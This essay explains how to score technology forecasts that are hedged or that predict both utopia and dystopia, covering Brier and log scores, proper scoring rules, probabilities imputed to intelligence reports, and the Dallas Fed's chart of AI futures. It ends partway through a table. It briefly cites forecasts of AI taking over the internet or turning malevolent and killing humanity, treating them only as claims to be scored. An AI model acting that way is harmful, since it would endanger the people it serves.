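# How to score technology forecasts that are hedged or that predict both utopia and dystopia

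## What makes a forecast impossible to prove wrong?

Governments, investors and researchers use technology forecasts to decide what to fund and what to guard against. They can judge whether a forecaster deserves trust by comparing the forecasts with what later happened, but only if some outcome would have counted against the forecasts. Many forecasts fail that condition. Hedged forecasts describe the event, date or likelihood so loosely that a wide range of outcomes fits. Two-sided forecasts present both a very good future and a very bad one, often without giving odds for either.

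The physicist Stephen Hawking predicted in October 2016 that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and added that nobody yet knew which. He was speaking at the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, and the full speech is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

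Read strictly, Hawking's sentence rules out a future in which powerful AI arrives and has only middling effects. In practice, it is hard to prove wrong. Hawking was right if AI ends most disease by 2060, and also if it helps a small group enslave everybody else. If by 2060 AI has changed life only about as much as the washing machine did, a defender can reply that truly powerful AI has not arrived yet, or that its best or worst effects are still ahead, since "ever" sets no deadline. So nobody can use the sentence to learn whether he saw the future of AI more clearly than anyone else. This is no great criticism of Hawking, who was making a case for research, not entering a forecasting contest.

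### Ways out of a test

The simplest way to make a forecast impossible to prove wrong is to leave off the date. In November 2010, 23 academics, economists and money managers signed a letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warning that the central bank's bond-buying risked "currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was low, and Bloomberg (2014) reporters interviewed nine of the signatories. Everyone who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson referred them to a post in which he had written: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said: "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." US inflation surged in 2021, which counts as a hit because the warning had no date.

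*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two defences that forecasters use when a prediction hasn't come true: the "close-call counterfactual" (it almost happened) and the "off-on-timing" defence (it will happen eventually). If a forecast has no date, the forecaster can always use the timing defence.

A forecast with a date can still be impossible to prove wrong if the event is vaguely defined. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. A 1983 forecast that large absentee-owned corporate farms would not make up "a significant number"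 of farms has the same problem. Occasionally every reasonable reading of a vague forecast turns out false, but loose wording still lets a forecaster redefine the event afterwards. Jim Grant, another signatory of the 2010 letter, told Bloomberg that there was plenty of inflation, "not at the checkout counter, necessarily, but on Wall Street".

Words like "could" and "may" leave a forecast's probability open, just as a missing date leaves its timing open. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, so a forecaster who uses the phrase can claim foresight if the event happens and caution if it doesn't. Readers also assign their own probabilities to such phrases. Muehlhauser retells a story about 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of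 Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. Kennedy took them as much more encouraging than that, and the invasion failed.

*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports two warnings made in September 2026 by people at the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Amodei's window is much shorter, but if AI hasn't taken over the internet by the autumn of 2027, he still won't have been proved wrong, because he said only that it could. (He may have meant that AI will be capable of it, which tests of the models might settle, but that is a different claim from a forecast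 that AI will do it.) Hubinger's forecast has a deadline and a number, though "more than 10%" includes both 11% and 90%.

A pair of predictions also can't be proved wrong if together they cover every outcome, as in "it will rain tomorrow or it won't". Hawking's sentence comes close to this, as do some remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*: the good case is "so unbelievably good" that anyone describing it sounds crazy, and the bad case is "lights out for all of us". Official documents tend to list more possibilities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a government summary of an international expert report, includes the possibilities that AI progress "could slow or plateau" by 2030 or could continue. I would not discourage such lists.

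A good forecast starts with a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and gives the odds of each. These examples leave out the odds.

Hawking's speech also has an escape clause. He said that success in creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". A warning of this form would be contradicted only if nobody learned to avoid the risks and civilisation survived anyway. But Hawking gave no way to tell whether people had learned except by whether the disaster happened, so civilisation's survival could always be taken as evidence that they had. Tetlock and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts that begin "all else equal", because other conditions never stay equal outside a laboratory.

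Nostradamus, the sixteenth-century French physician, used most of these devices at once. In *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts 942 obscure verses, undated and in no order, so after any notable event somebody can find one that fits. Alexander observes that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has the opposite problem. Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy was the final form of government, and commentators have declared him refuted after nearly every crisis since. Alexander himself gives the thesis about a C-minus. Without an agreed way to settle a forecast, readers can arbitrarily declare it right or wrong.

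### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick check for most of these faults. Ronald Howard described it in 1988 as asking whether a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading could tell if the event happened, without first asking what the question meant. Howard later taught that the clairvoyant has no judgement, so the question must not require any judgement to answer.

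A clairvoyant could not score Hawking's sentence without knowing which systems count as powerful, who decides what is best for humanity, and when to stop watching. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people say "AIs can never reason" but avoid claims like "An AI system will never beat a human at Go", because a single loss by a human would refute the second. They also say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, rather than that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. To score even the exam claim, a clairvoyant would need to know which department's exam, by what year, and with what tools. Carlini partly answers this by defining an AI system as one that may do anything as long as it receives no human input.

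In practice, the answers go into the resolution criteria, which are the written rule and data source that decide whether the event occurred. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for an AI agent that vets draft questions. The agent looks for undefined terms, an unclear date, thresholds that leave open whether "50%" means at least 50% or more than 50%, and technicalities that might settle the question against its spirit. It then rates the data source from 0 to 100, where 100 means that "no two informed and well-intentioned people would reasonably disagree". This rating is needed because a human judge in 2040 will have only the statistics that people have collected, whereas a clairvoyant knows every fact.

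### What a score measures

A forecast is scorable if it has a defined event, a date, a probability and a way to settle whether the event happened. A formula can then grade it. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published the best-known one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For each possible outcome, it subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible one. (Many later studies count only one side of a yes/no question, which halves the score.) Another formula, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 at best and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

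| Probability given to "yes" | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 | minus infinity |

The forecast "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" always comes true, so a forecaster can give it 100% and earn a perfect Brier score of 0 and a perfect log score of 0. But the listener learns nothing from it. A raw score therefore can't show skill unless it is compared with a baseline, a simple alternative forecast of the same events.

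In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave a probability of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecasts scored 0.19. A baseline forecast of 30% every time, based only on knowing that it rains three times in ten, would have scored a worse 0.42. Meteorologists turn this gap into a skill score, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as the improvement over the baseline divided by the largest possible improvement. Here that is (0.42 − 0.19) / 0.42, or about 0.55. A forecast that only matches the baseline gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. For the rain-or-no-rain statement, the baseline is already perfect, which leaves no room for skill, and the calculation gives zero divided by zero.

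When no past frequency exists, equal odds can serve as the baseline. The answer options in Tetlock's early questions covered every possible outcome without overlapping, so he could compare his experts with what he called a dart-throwing chimp, which gives each option equal odds. Whatever happens, the chimp scores 0.5 on a two-way question and about 0.67 on a three-way question.

Baselines matter for near-certainties too. Anyone can build a good record from forecasts such as Muehlhauser's example that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of the forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 guarded against this by choosing questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing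 raw scores from different sets of questions, because some subjects are harder to predict.

### Calibration and honest reporting

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. A single outcome tells us very little about calibration, since rain after a 25% forecast doesn't make the forecast wrong. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that rain was more common when the stated probability was higher, but that it fell on only about half of the occasions in the top band, 80% and above. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

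Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated by repeatedly giving heads a 50% chance on a fair coin. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair it with sharpness, which is how far the forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes, and they consider the sharpest calibrated forecaster the best. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32, while constant even odds always score 0.5.

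Would the same forecaster do better by saying something else? Brier worried about this in 1950. Under many schemes of the time, he wrote, forecasters could gain by "hedging" or "playing the system", by which he meant reporting something other than what they believed (a separate matter from loose wording). His formula removes the temptation. Suppose someone believes that the probability is q but states p. On a yes/no question the expected Brier score works out as

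2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)².

The left-hand term depends only on how uncertain the event is. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the same term on the halved scale, q(1 − q). The right-hand term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.32 if they report 80%, and 0.40 if they cautiously report 60% or boldly report 100%.

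A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a broad consensus across disciplines that scoring rules should be proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, is an improper penalty, because someone who believes 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and only 0.20 for claiming certainty. Skill scores can also reward misreporting, because dividing by the baseline's score generally makes a proper rule improper, although Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the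 number of independent forecasts grows.

### Uncertainty and vagueness

Scoring does not give unsure forecasters a good reason to be vague. Someone who gives 50% to each of a hundred well-defined events scores 0.5 on every one. That score is poor, but it shows that the person did no better than a coin toss on those questions. Someone who says only that each event "may well happen" might hold exactly the same beliefs, but their forecasts can't be scored because they give no number to put into the formula.

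Geoffrey Wood, an economist who signed the 2010 letter, told Bloomberg that timing is "close to totally unpredictable". Even if that is true, a forecaster can express uncertainty about timing as probabilities. Wood could have given, say, a 15% chance that US consumer prices would rise by more than 4% in some calendar year before 2015, a 25% chance that this would first happen between 2015 and 2024, and a 60% chance that it would happen later or never. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, and a clairvoyant could tell which, so the forecast can be scored even though it expresses a lot of uncertainty.

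An honest forecaster may be able to say only that a probability lies between 10% and 40%. As *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains, the classical proper scoring rules are built for precise forecasts, so they cannot grade such a range until someone picks a number from it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is of this type. It is far more informative than "could", but two scorers who filled it in with 11% and 50% would give him quite different marks. Carlini's reason for asking people to attach a confidence to each prediction applies here: when a forecast fails, the number shows whether the forecaster was confidently wrong or just guessing.

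## Can hedged wording be scored after the fact?

To grade a hedged forecast, a scorer has to supply whatever the forecaster left out, usually the probability and sometimes the date. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method for this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* and tried it on intelligence documents. Their method gives sensible results for a large batch of forecasts but is unreliable for a single one, and the score always depends partly on how readers interpret the wording.

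### Readers supply the probability

The researchers used a fixed protocol to list every event that each document's authors forecast without conditions, keeping the original wording, however vague. Several readers then received the list and the document, and wrote down the probability they thought the document implied for each event, setting aside their own beliefs. If the authors had given no time period, the researchers chose one. The imputed probability is the average of the readers' numbers.

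Two or sometimes three raters, who were either subject experts or professional document researchers, then independently judged whether each event had happened. They saw each event only as a past-tense statement that gave no hint of what the authors had expected. They could answer that the event did or didn't happen, that they leaned one way, or that they didn't know. The majority verdict counted, and one rater's verdict was enough if the others didn't know. The researchers could then measure accuracy just as they would for numerical forecasts.

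In one of the documents, a joint judgement on Iraq issued in January 2007, the US intelligence agencies forecast that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" there. Two readers took this to mean an 80% and an 85% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver, and a third declined to give a number. One rater judged that outsiders had been a major driver and the other didn't know, so the forecast was counted as badly wrong. The agencies also wrote that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. The researchers listed this as a forecast that Turkey would eliminate it, which is a stronger claim. Readers gave that forecast 70%, 50% and 30%, the raters disagreed about whether it had come true, and the researchers dropped it.

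Nine of the 14 documents came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two from the US intelligence agencies. They contained 237 forecast events, and for all but one, most readers were willing to give a probability. Three people read every document. On the 201 events where all three gave a probability, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical answers, was 0.70. Six people read the two government documents, and their agreement was lower, at 0.62. Some readers also inferred higher probabilities than others from the same words, with one reader's averaging 71% and another's 62%.

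The raters settled 187 of the events, of which 115 had happened. Readers gave an average of 74% to the events that happened and 52% to those that didn't, which is weak discrimination between the two groups. The average distance between probability and outcome was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for someone who said 50% every time. Calibration was better. Of the events that readers put at around 90%, 41 out of 51 happened, as did 17 out of 29 of those at around 70%. On average, the observed frequency was 11 percentage points away from the imputed probability, which is about as close as in studies where experts gave numbers directly.

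Lehner and colleagues think the weak discrimination comes mostly from what authors choose to write about. People who write short documents for policymakers leave out near-certainties and tend to describe what will probably happen, so 61% of the imputed probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of around 75% would have an average error of about 0.37 and almost no discrimination. This is a fair defence, but the good calibration isn't much of an achievement. About 61% of the events happened, so always saying 61% would have been perfectly calibrated.

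Eleven of the documents were several years old when the readers saw them, so the readers may have known what happened and unintentionally let that influence how they read the forecasts. To check, the researchers had readers impute probabilities to three Stratfor documents at the start of 2011, before most of the events could have occurred. Calibration was about the same as for comparable older documents, and discrimination was better. The check showed no sign of hindsight bias, though three documents can't rule it out in general.

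AI agents already vet draft forecasting questions, and a language model could impute probabilities to thousands of old technology forecasts for very little money. But hindsight would be harder to exclude than with human readers, because if a model was trained on text written after the forecast period, its training data probably include the outcomes. A model whose training data end before the period begins would be safer, and would be the equivalent of the 2011 readers.

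### When the judges get the outcome wrong

When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed only 79% of the time. From this the researchers estimated how often a rater was right. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79,

which gives a of about 0.88. A rater who is wrong 12% of the time sounds disastrous for a scoring exercise, yet it made little difference to the calibration results. Errors pull observed frequencies towards 50%. If 75% of a set of events really happened and raters are right 90% of the time, they will report that 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% happened. The researchers ran this calculation backwards. For the events imputed at around 90%, it raised the observed frequency from 80% to 84%, slightly closer to what the readers had understood.

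Judges' errors distort individual scores more. A forecaster who always gives 90% to what actually happens should get a Brier score of 0.02 every time. If the judges are wrong on 12% of the events, the expected score becomes 0.88 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 1.62, or about 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.50 with or without the errors, so the errors shrink the gap between a very good forecaster and an ignorant one. The log score is even more vulnerable, since a single wrong verdict gives minus infinity to anyone who said 100%. Errors also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a proper scoring rule rewards people for predicting what the judges will decide. If the judges are right 90% of the time, someone who believes an event is 75% likely does best by saying 70%.

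The correction for errors also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters who use the same newspaper, or who share a loose idea of what a "major driver" is, can agree and both be wrong, in which case the 79% overstates their accuracy. Another 50 of the 237 events never got a usable verdict. These probably include many of the vaguest forecasts, so the published scores cover the more clearly worded four-fifths.

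### How widely readings differ

The spread among those readers is not unusual. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which people's readings of "likely" ran from 30% to 80%. Readings of phrases about possibility vary at least as much. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. So even people who agree on the wording of a hedged forecast may mean different probabilities by it, and "a real possibility" is no clearer than "a serious possibility".

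When readers disagree about what probability a phrase means, their average Brier score gets worse (higher). Suppose three readers take a phrase to mean 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.23. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.50, 0.98 and 1.62, which average 1.03. A single reader at 70%, the average of the three, would have scored 0.18 or 0.98. That is better by 0.05 in both cases, and the difference is always twice the variance of the readings. Researchers who average the readings before scoring therefore get a better score than actual readers would get on average if each used their own interpretation.

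### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

If the imputed numbers are good enough, researchers can use them to compare written analysis with other forecasting methods. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compares reports by US intelligence analysts with a prediction market, where people trade shares in possible outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Analysts from several agencies traded on this market with points instead of money, and several hundred did so regularly.

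The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 restricted reports that the agencies published between October 2012 and May 2014. For 71 of the questions, they replaced vague wording with checkable criteria. In an example they invented, a passage about a risk of "widespread internal violence" becomes a question about whether two groups will clash before 1 January 2014, with at least 100 deaths in one week and at least ten on each side. The other 28 questions kept fuzzy phrases such as "seek to confront", and the people who ran the market decided the outcomes.

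Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them, though most questions had only two or three readers. Each reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and imputed a probability from it. The reader then imputed a second probability that took into account events since publication, and finally gave an updated personal forecast. The researchers compared each imputed probability with the market price on the day the reader submitted it.

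The market's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the reports' were, with an average distance of 0.302 against 0.416. Vague wording in the question made little difference, as the market's lead was 0.127 on the fuzzy questions and 0.107 on the precise ones. Between 13 and 237 days passed before a report's questions went up for trading, so traders could have had newer information. If that explained the market's lead, the lead should have been larger after longer delays, but it was largest for questions posted within 35 days (0.170) and only 0.017 for those posted after 50 days. Letting readers take later events into account only cut the reports' error to 0.394.

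The reports and the market both overestimated how many events would happen. Readers thought the reports implied a probability of 40% to 60% for 22 events, of which two happened, and 60% to 80% for 24 events, of which eight happened. The market did better, but only four of the 15 events it put at 60% to 80% happened.

In *Too soon to tell* (2019), David Mandel, a psychologist who studies intelligence forecasting, recalculated the results using the 0 to 1 version of the Brier score. The market scored 0.188 and the imputed forecasts scored 0.252. Answering 50% to every yes/no question would score 0.25, so the reports, as these five people read them, did no better than guessing 50% every time.

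### Are imputed probabilities fair?

It would be harsh to conclude that the analysts knew nothing. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' numbers differed by 50 percentage points or more. Stastny and Lehner argue that if readings cluster tightly, their average fairly reflects what the report says, whatever its authors had in mind, and that if readings scatter, the report made no meaningful forecast. By that standard, more than a quarter of the questions had no meaningful forecast to score, yet the overall average still included them.

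Mandel doubts that the readers read the reports closely. They had just written down their own forecasts in the same format, and he thinks they fell back on those because it was difficult to extract one number from an entire report. The correlation between their own forecasts and the ones they imputed to the reports was 0.52. The readers' own first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's (0.194 against 0.188), and their accuracy fell only when they had to say what the report implied. The study may therefore have compared the market with the noisy judgments of five readers rather than with the report writers' forecasts.

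Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. If someone forecasts Toronto's average temperature for each month of next year and then copies out the forecasts on a weather website, the two lists will be strongly correlated because Toronto is warmer in summer, even though copying involves no bias. A fairer test is whether a reader's imputed numbers correlate more strongly with the reader's own forecasts than with other readers' forecasts. The correlation averaged 0.43 with a reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers', and they attribute roughly 12% of the variation in imputed numbers to bias.

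I find this convincing on the size of the bias, but it doesn't settle whether the scores are fair to the analysts. Lehner and Stastny reply that an analyst who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind, and that their study measured the reports as readers understood them. That is the right measure for an official deciding whether to rely on the reports or the market, because the official will also be a reader, but it is the wrong one for judging the analysts' foresight. In 37 cases a reader moved their own forecast away from the one the report seemed to make, and in 32 of these the change made it more accurate. The analysts had evidently put something useful into the reports that the apparent forecasts did not convey.

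If a technologist writes that some breakthrough "may well" come soon, a scorer can read the phrase as a 60% probability, but the technologist can reasonably object that he never gave that number. It would be better to publish the whole range of readings, or to ask him what probability he meant.

### What the words cost good forecasters

Studies that assign numbers to words can't show how much the forecaster knew before choosing the words. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, started with numerical forecasts instead. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band on a verbal scale and calculated how much worse the Brier score became.

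They tried four scales. The US intelligence agencies' official list of terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven bands, which are narrow at the ends. An earlier version had seven equal bands. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bands. Phrases such as "we assess" tell readers only that something is more likely than not, which makes two bands. The table gives the average increase in error, alongside each group's original score on the 0 to 1 version.

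| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Vague words worsen the scores of the best forecasters most, because their probabilities were the most precise. The superforecasters, the top 2% in each year of the tournament, could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability on average. The percentage increases in their scores are large partly because the scores were so close to zero. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004 on this scale, and rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bands, raises that to 0.0625.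 That is over 150 times worse, though still a good score. The median increases for superforecasters are smaller, at 55% for three bands and 142% for two.

Most of the lost accuracy came from rounding forecasts at the ends of the scale. With seven equal bands, rounding superforecasters' forecasts below about 14% made them 86% worse on average, while rounding forecasts near 50% made them less than 2% worse. Among forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme forecasts slightly improved the typical score. That would be expected if many of them were overconfident, since rounding 100% down to 93% reduces the penalty for people who shouldn't have said 100%.

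Friedman and colleagues found that people don't need to be mathematically minded to benefit from using exact numbers. Once they accounted for forecasting skill, education and numeracy did not predict who could make fine distinctions, but an hour of training in probability and working in a group did.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about technology forecasts. First, the rounding assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its band. Real readers don't, so using words instead of numbers probably loses more accuracy than the study estimates. Second, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the data can't show whether a forecaster looking 20 years ahead can distinguish 60% from 70%. If long-range forecasters are more like the untrained group, an agreed scale with seven terms would lose very little accuracy,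 and a missing date or a vague event would be a much bigger problem than the word "likely".

### Forecasts given as a range

Some forecasters give a range of probabilities, such as "10 to 50%". Friedman and colleagues would replace the range with its midpoint. If every probability in the range seems equally plausible, the chance of the event is 30%, and the forecaster might as well say that. But a forecaster may have no view about which parts of the range are more plausible. The range is then the honest answer, which raises the question of whether a scoring rule can reward it.

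Judging a forecaster by the more favourable end of a range, the top if the event happens and the bottom if it doesn't, gives "0 to 100%" a perfect score every time. The scorer could add a penalty for width, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) show in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that this can make a range score worse than a single number, whatever the forecaster believes. With a penalty equal to the width, and the Brier score on its 0 to 1 version, where lower is better, "25 to 75%" scores 0.56 whatever happens and a plain 50% scores 0.25.

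It is a theorem that no continuous scoring rule that produces a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. The ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, illustrates why. A forecast of 30% scores 0.98 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't. Suppose the scorer gives "10 to 50%" a score of 1.00 or 0.20. Then 30% scores better in both cases, and nobody has a reason to give the range. Suppose instead that the range scores 0.90 or 0.15. Now somebody who believes exactly 30% expects 0.42 from saying so and about 0.38 from giving the range, so the rule is no longer proper for precise forecasts. With any other pair of scores, either some precise forecaster gains by claiming the range, or some precise forecast does at least as well as the range whatever happens. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that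 accuracy cannot be what makes imprecise beliefs rational.

Seidenfeld and colleagues give each forecast two scores instead of one, one for the bottom of its range and one for the top. They compare forecasts on one end first and use the other only to break ties. This rewards honesty from forecasters who judge each option by its worst case, but the ranking is awkward because one end of the range hardly ever affects it.

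Another way to score a range is by the loss from a decision based on it. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a range can be evaluated only in relation to a decision and a model of how the outcomes arise. In their scheme, a cautious decision-maker takes the action whose worst expected loss across the range is smallest, and the resulting loss is the forecast's score. Suppose an event would do $100 of damage and protection costs $40. Given a forecast of "10 to 50%", the worst expected loss without protection is $50, so the decision-maker buys protection, and the score is a loss of $40.

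A plain forecast of 50% would have led to the same purchase and the same score. The weakness of the scheme is that, for any given decision, a precise forecast can match some ranges, although an honest range never does worse than another forecast on a worst-case average. For any rival forecast, there is provably some decision on which the honest range does better. Here it could be an investment that costs 20 and pays 100 if the event happens. With a forecast of 50%, the decision-maker invests. With "10 to 50%", the worst expected return is 10, so the cautious choice is to keep the money.

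*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* randomizes the scoring. The decision-maker announces several ways of combining the probabilities in the range, with the odds of using each, and draws one only after the forecaster has reported. The forecaster can't know which part of the range will matter, so misstating either end is risky. For suitable decisions, this makes the score strictly proper.

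All of this requires a known decision-maker with known costs, which public technology forecasts rarely have. A scorer can still calculate the score at both ends of a forecast's range. For "10 to 50%", the Brier score is between 0.50 and 1.62 if the event happens, and between 0.02 and 0.50 if it doesn't.

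## How can a forecast of utopia or dystopia be made scorable?

A scorer who adds numbers to a hedged forecast years later is guessing at what its author meant, so it is better to get the numbers at the start. If the forecast is that technology will bring either utopia or dystopia, the forecaster has six things to do, in this order:

1. Choose a quantity that somebody will measure.
2. Separate how large the change will be from whether it will be good or bad.
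3. List the outcomes as a partition that includes "neither" and "both".
4. Set the thresholds, the date and the data source.
5. Give each outcome a probability.
6. Name a baseline.

For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank, published a chart in June 2025 that shows a utopia and a dystopia on the same axis but gives no probability for either.

### The Dallas Fed chart

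Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots US GDP per capita (the value of what the economy produces in a year divided by the population) from 1870 to 2024. It grew by about 1.9% a year throughout. Four lines extend the plot to 2050. The orange line continues the trend, and the green line adds a modest gain from AI. The red and purple lines depict a "technological singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy changes rapidly and unpredictably. In the benign version (red), machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, so GDP per capita shoots upwards. In the other (purple), the machines turn malevolent and humanity dies out, so GDP falls to zero.

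Sources differ on how much growth the green line adds. In Wynne and Derr's text, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would raise it from the 1.9% trend to 2.2%. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* also gives a boost of 0.3 points, but puts the growth rate at 2.1%, which is inconsistent with a 1.9% trend. Richey's *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, which calls the line "AI-boosted trend", gives 0.2 points, as does *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The label on the chart is therefore probably 2.1%, which doesn't match Wynne and Derr's text. The difference hardly matters for scoring, because after ten years GDP per capita would be 21% higher on the old trend, 23% higher at 2.1% and 24% higher at 2.2%.

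Wynne and Derr write that they see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and they call the modest gain more reasonable. Their article therefore forecasts a middle outcome, unlike Hawking's sentence about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. But anyone who saw only the chart, which spread widely in 2026, saw four futures with no odds. Richey complains that the extreme lines rest on no model and are "simply stories with axes". That is fair, but the axes do bring the stories closer to being scorable.

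The four lines don't cover every outcome, because the economy could easily run between them. The 0.3 points are the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs economists that goes up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. Growth at that median would be 3.4% a year, well above the green line and far from the red one. According to Moneywise, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank noticed another gap, a "damp squib" in which the AI bubble bursts or deflates and productivity barely gains. To score someone's view of the chart, we need regions that cover all the space between the lines.

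### Size and direction

GDP per capita is a good measure of the size of a change because the US government publishes it every quarter and both hopeful and fearful people have views about it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues that people who worry about AI and extreme optimists both expect an incredibly transformative technology. Much of the investment advice he has had from the worriers was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The two groups disagree about the direction of the change.

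GDP doesn't measure whether an outcome is closer to utopia or dystopia. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from Anthropic, model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In their model, AI also displaces workers, who must search for jobs in other occupations. With 15% growth, those workers could share in the gains, or the gains could go only to the owners of the machines.

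A dystopia may not show up in GDP until it is too late. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, who expects growth to continue at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

A utopia may not show up in GDP either, because GDP counts what people pay for and much of what AI produces is nearly free, as Huxiu notes. If machines gave everyone excellent medical care and schooling at no charge, GDP might even fall.

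So direction needs its own measures. The partition below uses world population, median US household income after inflation, and US life expectancy. Another forecaster might choose other measures, but exactly one row must turn out to be true.

| Outcome | What the statistics show at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Neither | US GDP per capita is more than two thirds of its earlier peak and less than twice that peak, and world population has not fallen by a tenth |
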